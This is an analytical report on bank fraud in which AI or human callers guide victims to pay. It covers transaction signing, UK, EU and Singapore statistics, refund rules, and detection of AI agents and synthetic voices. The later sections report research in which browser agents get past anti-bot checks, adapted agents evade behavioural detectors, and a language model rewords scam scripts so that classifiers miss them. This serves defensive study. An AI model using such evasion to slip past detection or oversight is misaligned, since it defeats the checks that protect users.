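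A recovery code printed and kept at home is the cheapest protection against being locked out. It needs at least 64 bits of randomness, or 13 randomly chosen letters and digits. It works without a device, but the customer can also read it out to a caller. A service can reduce that risk by requiring something else with the code, such as an authenticator the customer still has or a wait of a few days, and by printing on the sheet that staff will never ask for the code by phone.

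## Whether a customer guided by a caller will sign anyway

A caller who can't get into an account can ask its owner to send the money instead. The owner is then a guided victim, someone who follows an attacker's instructions on their own device and account. British banks call such a transfer authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer authorises it. Supporters of transaction signing hope that seeing the amount and payee on the screen will make the customer stop. Critics reply that if customers believe the caller, they will read both and sign anyway.

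### A payment that passes every check

Suppose a caller tells a bank customer that thieves have got into their account and that their savings must go to a "safe account" at once. The customer opens the bank's app and sends €4,800 to the account that the caller names. The bank runs all its usual checks:

| Check | What it is meant to catch | What it finds here |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | A lookalike site | The bank's real address |
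| Device | A thief's phone | The customer's own phone |
| Fingerprint or PIN | Somebody else holding the phone | The customer |
| Signature over amount and payee | An order that somebody altered on the way | €4,800 to the account the customer entered |
| Challenge | A repeated approval | A new approval |
| Payee's name | A name that doesn't belong to the account | A match, if the customer has the account holder's real name |

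The customer's signature proves that they approved this amount for this payee, but it can't show that the caller's reason for the payment was false. It also gives the bank stronger proof of who approved the payment, which makes it harder for the victim to argue that they never authorised it. Whether victims get their money back therefore depends mostly on refund rules.

### How much money customers send themselves

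The most detailed figures are British. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, just below the 2021 peak of £583.2 million. The number of cases rose 7% to 248,070.

| Type of scam | Lost in 2025 | Share of losses | Share of cases | Change in losses since 2024 | Share returned to victims |
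|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investment | £221.5m | 38% | 6% | +40% | 48% |
| Goods or services that never arrive | £118.1m | 20% | 71% | +20% | 78% |
| Fee for a prize, loan or deposit that doesn't exist | £58.4m | 10% | 10% | +65% | 60% |
| Caller posing as bank staff or police | £55.5m | 10% | 2% | −18% | 80% |
| Redirected invoice | £41.3m | 7% | 1% | −4% | 48% |
| Romance | £39.2m | 7% | 3% | +23% | 67% |
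| Posing as another organisation | £36.9m | 6% | 7% | −1% | 80% |
| Posing as the victim's chief executive | £5.6m | 1% | under 1% | −53% | 20% |

In the same year, thieves who got into accounts and made transfers themselves took £104.4 million through online, mobile and telephone banking, the lowest total since 2014. Customers' own payments to fraudsters were about twice as large as these transfers in 2020 and five and a half times as large by 2025. We would expect this if sign-in and payment checks were working and fraudsters had turned to the customers, although the figures can't prove that the checks caused the shift.

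The pattern is the same in the EU, where manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 (Payment Expert, 2025). It was the main type of credit transfer fraud in nearly all the countries that supplied data (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Losses from fraudulent credit transfers rose 16% to €2.2 billion in 2024 (EBA and ECB, 2025).

Singapore's police count "self-effected transfers", in which the victim sends the money and the scammer never controls the account. These made up 82.4% of reported scams in 2024 and 81.8% in 2025, according to Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026), and 80.8% in the first half of 2026, according to the force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The share has hardly changed, but scam losses in the first half of 2026 fell 17.9% from a year earlier, to S$410.6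 million. Fake investments accounted for 41% of those losses, callers posing as government officials for 22%, business email fraud for 14%, fake jobs for 9% and phishing for 2%.

None of these statistics separates AI callers from human ones. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports that UK Finance says AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals. But the types of fraud that grew in Britain mostly begin online, and those that usually begin with a phone call shrank. In Singapore, the number of scams that began with a phone call fell by 49% in a year. If AI agents are making many fraudulent calls, they have not yet raised the totals for scams that depend on calls.

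UK Finance's data on where scams start supports this only weakly. Scams that began by phone or text accounted for 45% of losses in 2022 and 28% in 2025. But over the same period, the share from scams whose origin the banks could not establish rose from 4% to 24%, and some of those scams may have begun with a call.

### Reading the payee and believing the caller

A customer may approve a wrong payment without reading it, or may read every detail and see nothing wrong. Transaction signing depends on customers reading and comparing the details, and evidence from sign-in gives reason to doubt that they do. People approved sign-in prompts without comparing the numbers, and more than half of the participants in the security-key experiment did not notice any phishing. These findings don't concern payments, so they don't show how often bank customers would miss a changed payee.

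Some cases in Singapore suggest that the problem extends to payments. The police describe messages from scammers who pose as a courier and ask for a small redelivery fee. Victims enter their card or banking details on a fake page and then approve the transaction with the digital token in their own bank's app. They discover the fraud when they see transactions they don't recognise. The police do not report what the app showed, so the victims may have missed a wrong amount, or the app may not have made it clear.

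Careful reading protects a customer who already knows what the screen should show. Someone who owes a plumber €480 can notice a different amount or a stranger's name. But a customer sending savings to a "safe account" has never seen the right account number and expects an unfamiliar one. The same is true of most fake investments. A clearer screen does little for these victims unless it also contradicts the caller's story.

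The fraud statistics can't show which of the two failures is more common, because UK Finance and the Singapore police publish cases and losses but not whether victims read the details. The mix of scams does suggest an answer, since most British losses came from investment, purchase, fee and romance scams, where the victim meant to pay the account that received the money but was mistaken about what the payment was for.

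### Checking the payee's name

Euro-area banks now check whether the payee name a customer types matches the name of the account holder. In Portugal, the central bank's service ran this check on 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). That figure shows how widely banks use the check but not how much fraud it stops.

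The check should help most against redirected invoices, where the customer expects to pay a particular company and a criminal has substituted another account. In Britain, where banks run a similar check, these cases fell from 4,721 in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025, while losses from fake investments doubled. Name checks would produce this pattern, but UK Finance credits prevention and customer education in general and doesn't measure the check on its own. Business accounts still suffered 68% of the losses from redirected invoices.

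A match means only that the name belongs to the account. It doesn't show that the account holder is honest, or that the account belongs to whoever the caller claims to be.

The check also fails if payees can choose the name that payers see. Singapore's instant payment service, PayNow, let personal customers display a nickname, and scammers used nicknames to pose as other people and organisations. The country's central bank and its banking association ended the feature for these customers on 6 June 2026.

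### Warnings that contradict the story

Banks can show a warning that fits the payment, for example that no bank ever asks a customer to move money to a safe account. Scams in which a caller poses as bank staff or police fell 80%, from 29,406 cases in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. UK Finance thinks these warnings, together with advertising, are the likely reason.

The explanation is plausible, since a warning also more than halved disclosure in the ViKing trial. But UK Finance offers it only as a probable cause and has no comparison group, and telephone companies and police were also acting against the same callers during those years.

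Losses from these scams fell by only 60%, so the average loss per case roughly doubled:

2021: £137.3 million / 29,406 = about £4,700

2025: £55.5 million / 6,016 = about £9,200

One explanation is that warnings stop the less convincing callers and leave the victims whom callers have prepared most thoroughly. Another is that criminals now choose richer targets. Either way, the remaining victims are those another general warning is least likely to reach.

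Total losses also fell very little. Between 2021 and 2025, annual losses to fake bank staff and police fell by £82 million, while losses to fake investments and purchases rose by £104 million. Different criminals may be responsible, so this doesn't prove that warnings merely moved the fraud. It does mean that a warning about one story doesn't protect customers from a different one.

### Delays, and people who step in

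A delay gives the customer time away from the caller. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would let customers set a maximum amount for each payment or period. When a customer raises the limit by app or phone, the new limit would take effect after four hours by default. Customers could shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change would also be delayed, so a caller couldn't talk a customer out of this protection during a single call.

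The delay applies only to raising the limit, so a customer whose limit is €5,000 can still send the €4,800 at once. The protection depends on customers setting low limits, which cautious people are probably more likely to do.

A four-hour delay is long enough to undermine a lie that depends on panic, but not one that a fraudster has built up over weeks. British romance scams involve an average of 9.7 payments, and UK Finance notes that victims of investment scams take longer than other victims to realise what has happened.

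Another person can interrupt the caller's story more effectively than a screen can. Britain's Banking Protocol trains branch staff to spot signs that a criminal may have targeted a customer, and to call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had paid £16,000 for guttering returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers and were waiting outside in a van.

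The scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 a call. APP victims lost £35.8 million through branches in the same year. The amounts don't cover the same crimes, since the scheme also catches dishonest traders who take card payments, but they suggest that trained staff stop a substantial share of the fraud attempted in branches. However, only 6% of APP losses went through branches, while 52% went through mobile apps, so few victims meet any staff.

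Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, a police unit that works with the banks, contacts people while a scam is still in progress. The police say that these interventions prevented at least S$127.1 million of losses in the first half of 2026. By that estimate, losses would otherwise have been about S$538 million, so the interventions prevented nearly a quarter of them. The police don't explain how they estimate what a victim would have gone on to lose, and a different method could change the figure considerably.

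### Showing whether the bank is really calling

People are poor at judging whether a voice is genuine, but a bank can tell customers when it is calling them. Singapore's major retail banks have started sending an app notification at the start of each call to a customer. If someone claims to be from the bank and no notification appears, the customer has good reason to hang up. A cloned voice or forged caller number makes no difference, because the notification comes through the bank's own app.

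This works only if customers know to look for the notice and remember to do so during a frightening call. It can't expose a caller who poses as an investment adviser or a relative. In 94.2% of Singapore's cases of people posing as government officials, the victim first heard from someone who claimed to represent a bank, telephone company or other financial firm, and who then transferred the call to the supposed official. Where the first caller claimed to be from a bank, the missing notice could still end the scam before the transfer.

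The police don't report a measured effect for the notices. Scams that began with phone calls halved, which is consistent with the notices having an effect, but banks introduced them gradually, and in the same half-year the police shut down more than 47,500 mobile lines that scammers were using. Singapore also plans a single number prefix for government calls, which the police will try out first.

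A bank could also refuse or pause payments while the customer is on a call or sharing their screen. Honest customers often pay while on a call, for example when a builder reads out an account number, so blocking every payment made during a call would annoy many people for each victim it protected. Blocking only large payments to new payees would affect far fewer. British mobile networks already send banks real-time signals through the Scam Signal scheme. UK Finance calls the scheme valuable but publishes no results for it.

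The case for blocking screen-sharing may be weakening. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks, writes in the UK Finance report that fraud involving remote access has declined as criminals rely more on persuading people.

### Who bears the loss

Britain has required banks to refund victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud since October 2024. Before that, refunds depended on a voluntary code. The sending and receiving banks now share the cost (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026), so the bank that holds the fraudster's account also loses money. Banks may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. In the first year, they repaid 88% of the losses the rule covers.

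Victims recovered 61% of all APP losses in 2025, including losses outside the rule, up from 56% in 2024. The rule excludes international transfers, larger businesses and anything above £85,000, although banks may choose to pay more.

The European Parliament's economic committee approved the EU's regulation on 1 December 2026, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so victims could not use the new refund right until late 2028 at the earliest. The name check will extend to all credit transfers six months later.

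| | Britain, since October 2024 | EU, Article 59 of the planned regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scams covered | Most APP fraud within Britain | A fraudster posing as the customer's own bank |
| Who can claim | Individuals, very small businesses and charities | Consumers |
| Maximum refund | £85,000 | The full amount |
| What the victim must do | Claim within 13 months | Tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police |
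| When a bank may refuse | Gross negligence | Justified suspicion of fraud or gross negligence by the customer |
| Who pays | Sending and receiving banks | The customer's bank, with a possible claim against an online platform |

The European rule puts the burden of proof on the bank. The bank has 15 business days to refund the customer or explain its refusal. It must ask for the customer's account of events before deciding that the customer was grossly negligent, and it may not treat silence as an admission. In the compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a bank that misses the refund deadline can be fined, and each country must set the maximum fine at 10% of annual turnover or higher.

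Article 59 covers only customers deceived by a fraudster who poses as their own bank and uses "communication channels attributed to" it, such as a call that displays the bank's number. Payments to a fake relative, police officer or investment adviser don't qualify. In Britain, scams by callers posing as bank staff or police accounted for 10% of APP losses in 2025, so a rule limited to bank impersonation would have covered less than a tenth of those losses. Such a rule would still cover many of the AI calls that matter most here, those claiming that something is wrong with a bank account.

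The boundary will also cause disputes. If a call begins with someone posing as a bank employee and ends with someone posing as a police officer, as often happens in Singapore, the bank and the victim could disagree about which impostor the victim was obeying. They could also disagree about how the quoted wording applies to a caller who claims to be from the bank but calls from an ordinary number.

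Until the new rules apply, victims in the EU bear most of the cost. Customers bore 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, or about €1.9 billion of €2.2 billion. More recently, customers in Ireland bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to all payment fraud in 2025, or 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

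### Whether banks should pay

The main argument for making banks pay is that they can do more than customers to prevent the loss. A bank handles thousands of payments and can notice that an account opened last week is receiving money from strangers, which a victim on a call can't see. EU lawmakers made this argument for the new rule, according to TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud*.

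A refund rule also gives banks a reason to use what they know. The average fraudulent payment in Britain was about £1,100 in 2025. Suppose that one in every 100 payments flagged by a bank is a fraud of that size, and that phoning each customer costs £5:

expected loss per flagged payment = 0.01 × £1,100 = £11

The call costs the sending bank £5. It saves the bank £11 if the bank bears the whole loss, and £5.50, still slightly more than the cost, if two banks split the loss equally. If the customer bears the loss, the bank saves nothing.

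The best evidence from Britain supports the rule. An independent evaluation, which the Payment Systems Regulator published in July 2026, found that the rule brought net benefits in its first year and cut fraud by £73 million. UK Finance, however, reported a 19% rise in losses for 2025. That period overlaps with the evaluation's but doesn't match it, and UK Finance also counts payments outside the rule. Both figures can be right if the £73 million is a comparison with what would have happened without the rule, but it then depends heavily on how the evaluators estimated what would have happened.

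The 2025 figures give little support to opponents' argument that customers who expect refunds will take less care. Any such effect should be clearest in purchase scams, because buyers choose whom to pay and the share of losses returned to victims rose from 62% to 78% that year. Cases rose by 5%, less than in 2024 (7%) or 2023 (34%). The average loss did grow. UK Finance attributes the longer-term increase to criminals asking for more, though buyers taking bigger risks would have the same effect. The argument is even weaker for impersonation scams, since few people would go through such a call because they expected a refund. Victims of those scams got back 80% of their money, and the number of cases fell.

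A refund also leaves the criminals with the money. UK Finance stresses this, and is right that moving a loss from customers to banks doesn't reduce it. The benefit has to come from banks stopping more payments, which also delays honest customers. A bank that bears the whole loss may hold up house purchases and wages to avoid a small risk. The £85,000 limit restrains this a little by capping what a bank can lose on one claim.

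Criminals may also move to payments that the British rule doesn't cover, such as international transfers. APP losses through these transfers rose by 40% in 2025 to £69.6 million, twice as fast as losses overall. But they had already doubled in 2024, when the rule was in force for only three months, so the rule can't be the only cause.

The banks' strongest complaint is that they are the only industry that has to pay. UK Finance traces 66% of British APP cases to online sources and 17% to telecommunications, and argues that platforms and telephone companies profit from traffic that includes fraud. The EU has partly accepted this argument. A platform that leaves fraudulent content online after someone reports it may have to repay the bank that refunded the victim, and telephone and internet companies must take steps to detect and stop impersonation on their networks. The complaint is about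 how companies should split the bill once the victim has been repaid. It doesn't justify leaving the loss with a customer when the fraud passed through their bank, phone company and social network.

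## Whether behaviour gives away an AI agent or a guided victim

A bank that has to refund scam victims has good reason to spot fraud before the money leaves. Behavioural and contextual signals let it check for fraud without the customer's help, but they could fail in two ways. An AI agent operating a stolen account might come to act like a person, which would weaken the evidence from typing, pointer movements and the browser. A guided victim uses their own phone in their usual way, so that evidence shows nothing wrong, however good the software is.

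### Telling AI agents from people

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded seven AI agents that can operate a web browser, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome. Each agent made 1,000 visits to a test website, where it booked a flight, shopped or posted in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. The researchers trained software to identify whether each visit came from a person or an agent, and which agent. They scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

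| Evidence | F1 on tasks seen in training | F1 on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and system traces | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Typing, scrolling and pointer | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The agents were easy to recognise. Their pointers jumped straight to each button, and they either filled in text all at once or typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. The students were much slower and less regular. Browser traces did worse mainly because three of the agents left identical traces on the same computer, but a bank has little need to tell one agent from another. The drop on unfamiliar tasks is more worrying because a bank can't train its software on everything a customer might do. Part of that drop may also be confusion between agents.

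With both kinds of evidence, the software needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy. The agent in Fang and colleagues' experiment took about three minutes to complete a bank transfer, so a minute would leave time to stop the payment.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) used only technical traces from nearly 1,400 visits and ignored behaviour. Software that combined the network address, the opening message of the encrypted connection and the browser's properties identified the visitor correctly 99.3% of the time. The network address alone gave 59.6%, and the browser's properties alone 93.1%. The human visits came from two Linux computers, so a bank whose customers use thousands of different devices should expect lower accuracy.

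Websites don't always block the agents they could recognise. Two of the six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every anti-bot tool on the test sites, including puzzles meant to stop machines. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked one of seven agents, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the tools probably relied on Manus declaring its identity.

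Many detectors have trouble with AI agents partly because they sort visitors into only two groups, people and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such classifiers on people and conventional bots, then tested them on sessions recorded from Claude. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of the Claude sessions as human. When the researchers added a third group for AI agents, the software identified every agent session. The human sessions came from people solving puzzles and the agent sessions from tasks such as filling in forms, so the software may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart.

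### When agents act more like people

Choudhary and colleagues also tested agents whose pointer movements imitated a person's, and their software still caught all of them. The software relied on traces left by the program that controlled the browser, and better pointer movements did not remove those traces. This method works only as long as agents use that kind of program.

Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that published detectors classified a specially adapted agent's behaviour as human. In a separate test on live websites, the same agent got past the defences 89% of the time. The time between its actions could still help defenders.

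Researchers have also looked for differences that are harder to disguise. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and three leading AI models. The models matched people's scores on 13 of the tasks. On those 13, software that used only the scores ranked a random person as more human than a random model 55% of the time, when chance would be 50%. When it used information about how each task was done, such as the order of the choices made, the figure rose to 88%.

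That advantage also shrank against Centaur, a research model built to resemble people and trained on millions of human decisions. On three of the tasks, the classifier mistook 44% of Centaur's runs for human, compared with 20% or less for the leading commercial models. Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, so they have an interest in such tests, though the 44% result is unfavourable to their own method.

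The tests suggest that detectors will catch criminals who use ordinary agents but miss those who use specially adapted ones. Adapted agents may not stay rare, since criminals already sell each other phishing kits.

These experiments tested whether a visitor was a person, but a bank needs to know whether the visitor is its customer, and it has that customer's history to compare against. An agent that types like a person is still using a browser and network that the customer may never have used. Such a comparison caught 78% of the real takeovers at Telenor, and imitating people in general does not defeat it. Imitation also doesn't help an agent that lacks the customer's passkey.

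### Customers who use their own agents

Automation used to be a strong sign of abuse because few honest customers had any reason to automate a visit to their bank. Now many people have an assistant that can browse and buy for them. Wang and colleagues put the number of Claude for Chrome users at 6 million. Fayolle and colleagues point out that some websites will want to admit these agents, for example to sell a train ticket.

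Suppose customers' own agents conduct 2% of a bank's million sessions, and thieves' agents conduct 100. Both numbers are invented.

share of agent sessions that are fraudulent = 100 / 20,100 = 0.5%

Even a perfect detector of AI agents would find an honest customer's assistant 199 times out of 200. The bank has to combine the evidence of automation with other signals:

| Who is operating the account | Device and network | Typing and pointer |
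|---|---|---|
| Customer | Familiar | Human |
| Customer's agent, on the customer's computer | Familiar | Machine-like |
| Customer's agent, on its provider's servers | Unfamiliar | Machine-like |
| Thief's agent | Unfamiliar | Machine-like, or imitating a person |
| Guided victim | Familiar | Human |

The bank can't reliably tell the third row from the fourth by watching the session. Blocking both would stop customers from using a legitimate service, and allowing both would let the thief in. This is the main practical reason to want honest agents to identify themselves.

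### Agents that identify themselves

The leading proposal is Web Bot Auth, in which the company that runs an agent signs part of each web request so the website can verify whose agent is visiting. Cloudflare has built a similar scheme, Signed Agents, so websites can set different rules for people, bots and agents that declare themselves. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests.

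Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues name four of their seven agents (Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern) as not participating. A thief's agent has no reason to sign either, but a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud while so many honest agents don't sign. If most honest agents signed, unsigned automation would become suspicious again.

A signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but a bank also needs to know whether the customer gave that agent permission. The customer could grant permission once with a passkey and limit what the agent may do. For payments, the agent could prepare the order and the customer could approve the amount and payee on their own phone. This would use the transaction signing that European banks already need, and it would keep a stolen or misled agent from sending money by itself.

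### What a guided victim's session still shows

None of this helps when the caller has persuaded the customer to do everything themselves. The remaining evidence is the circumstances of the payment, such as a phone call in progress, a payee the customer has never paid, or an unusual series of steps.

The best-developed signal is the phone call, which British mobile networks report to banks through the Scam Signal scheme. According to Telefónica's *Scam Signal API*, the bank learns whether a call is in progress, who placed it, when it began and how long it has lasted, but not what anyone said.

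The published results come from the companies involved:

- GSMA's *Mobile and Banking Industries Join Forces to Fight Fraud*, from the mobile operators' trade body, reports that a three-month pilot by Vodafone improved scam detection by 30% at a major British bank.
- GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025) quotes a consultant at FICO, which sells the signal as part of its fraud software, who put the improvement at up to 40%, with a "false positive rate of 3:1".

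Three false alarms for each real one would be a very good ratio, because a quarter of the alarms would be real. In the earlier example of a detector applied to every session, fewer than one in 100 were real. But GSMA doesn't say how many scams the banks caught before, so its figures don't show how many they now miss. If a bank used to catch 20 scams in 100, a 40% improvement would raise that to 28.

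The signal also covers only some scams, since someone who pays a fake online shop usually isn't on the phone to the fraudster. It is better suited to scams in which the fraudster calls and claims to be from the bank.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which also sells fraud detection, looks at the receiving account as well as the phone call. According to FF News, it considers whether the account is new or has recently received risky payments. This evidence is especially useful against a persuasive caller because it doesn't depend on how the victim behaves.

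The case for hesitation as a sign of a guided victim is weaker. Rautenbach, in *The overlooked signals behind APP fraud*, argues that fraudsters' coaching leaves signs in the banking session that a bank can detect. This is plausible because a person waiting for instructions may pause in odd places or switch back and forth between screens. But Rautenbach is a product marketing manager, and the argument needs measurements to support it. Honest customers also hesitate when they pay a large sum to someone new. A customer buying a car may raise a payment limit, add a payee and send most of their savings in ten minutes, and a scammer with a "safe account" story would want a victim to take the same steps.

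Google uses a narrower combination of signals. Its *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with a number that isn't in their contacts. The user can end the call with one tap, and has to wait 30 seconds before continuing. Few honest customers will meet all these conditions at once, so the warning should rarely annoy anyone. Google extended it to most major British banks after a pilot that it says helped thousands of people end dangerous calls, but it doesn't say how many people saw the warning and carried on. The protection misses callers who never ask to see the screen, and fraudsters have been relying less on remote access.

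Another approach, studied in independent research, is to ask the customer. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) studies conversations in which a bank asks about a suspicious payment. In one example, a customer confirms paying $500 in gift cards, then explains that a utility company insisted on them, and then that the company had threatened to cut off the power. Together, the three answers make the scam plain, which no single click in the banking app would have done.

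The method has limits because customers often remember events only in fragments, and a scammer who is still on the line can tell them what to answer. The study also found that scammers adapt their stories to the season, so a fixed list of questions would go out of date. Because phoning customers costs money, the method is best suited to payments that other signals have already flagged.

### Detecting a synthetic voice

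Software could also examine the call itself. A bank can analyse the voice of someone who rings its help desk, but it has no access to the audio when a fraudster rings a customer, so a detector for those calls has to run on the phone or in the network.

Detectors of synthetic speech are very accurate in tests. The system in *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reached an equal error rate of 1.45% over 14 collections of recordings, the lowest of any public system on the leaderboard. At that setting, a bank that took 100,000 calls a day from humans would wrongly flag about 1,450 of them, so it would need a quick second check for those callers.

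Deepfake voice detectors are much less accurate on voices that weren't in their training data. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a detector on 326 clips, about half of them from eight recent speech generators not used in its training, and found that its performance "collapses". That test set is small, but *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites similar results on a larger set of fakes that people encountered online in 2024. The detectors' ranking scores there fell by about 50% from earlier benchmarks. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a detector that began near 1 would end up close to guessing.

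These results mean that criminals will be ahead of the detectors for a while each time they adopt a new speech generator. Detection is also difficult during live calls, because a warning has to rely on the first few seconds of sound. Most detectors analyse a complete recording, and researchers have studied detection from such short clips much less.

Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would only partly show whether a call is a scam, because honest companies use synthetic voices too and many scam callers are human. A warning that the voice is artificial could be useful when the caller claims to be the customer's daughter, who has no reason to use one, but it is much less useful when the caller claims to be the bank's automated line.

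### Monitors that listen for a scam

Other software looks for signs of a scam in what the caller says, whether the caller is a person or an AI. Google has added AI scam detection to its phone and messaging apps.

A monitor has to recognise the scam early, before the customer has read out a code or sent money. *PreScam* (2026) lets researchers test how well software can predict the course of a scam from its opening exchanges. Its conversations were reconstructed from reports that victims sent to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. They reflect real scams, but a victim's summary leaves out much of what a monitor would hear.

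Callers can also reword their scripts to avoid detection. Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Like a Phisher*, trained ten classifiers on transcripts of real Korean scam calls and ordinary conversations. The classifiers averaged 97.7% accuracy on new transcripts. After a language model reworded the scam transcripts, the classifiers detected only 81.4% of them on average.

The classifiers varied widely around that average, as the worst fell to 64.5% and the best still caught 95.9%. All ten were simple, inexpensive programs, so the result doesn't show how well a monitor built on a modern language model would do. The two averages are also not quite comparable, because the first includes ordinary conversations and the second covers only scams.

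Li and colleagues used an automatic measure to check that the reworded scripts kept roughly the same meaning, but they did not test the scripts on people. A script that evades a classifier may also be less frightening or harder to follow. Still, rewording a script cost less than a cent, so criminals could afford to try many versions.

A monitor would be harder to evade if it focused on what the caller asks for. The story and the wording can change from call to call, but a thief who wants a sign-in code has to get the victim to disclose it, and one who wants a payment has to give an account to pay. The phone could warn the customer at that moment, regardless of the earlier conversation. This would cause more false alarms, because a son helping his mother pay a bill over the phone would also read out an account number.
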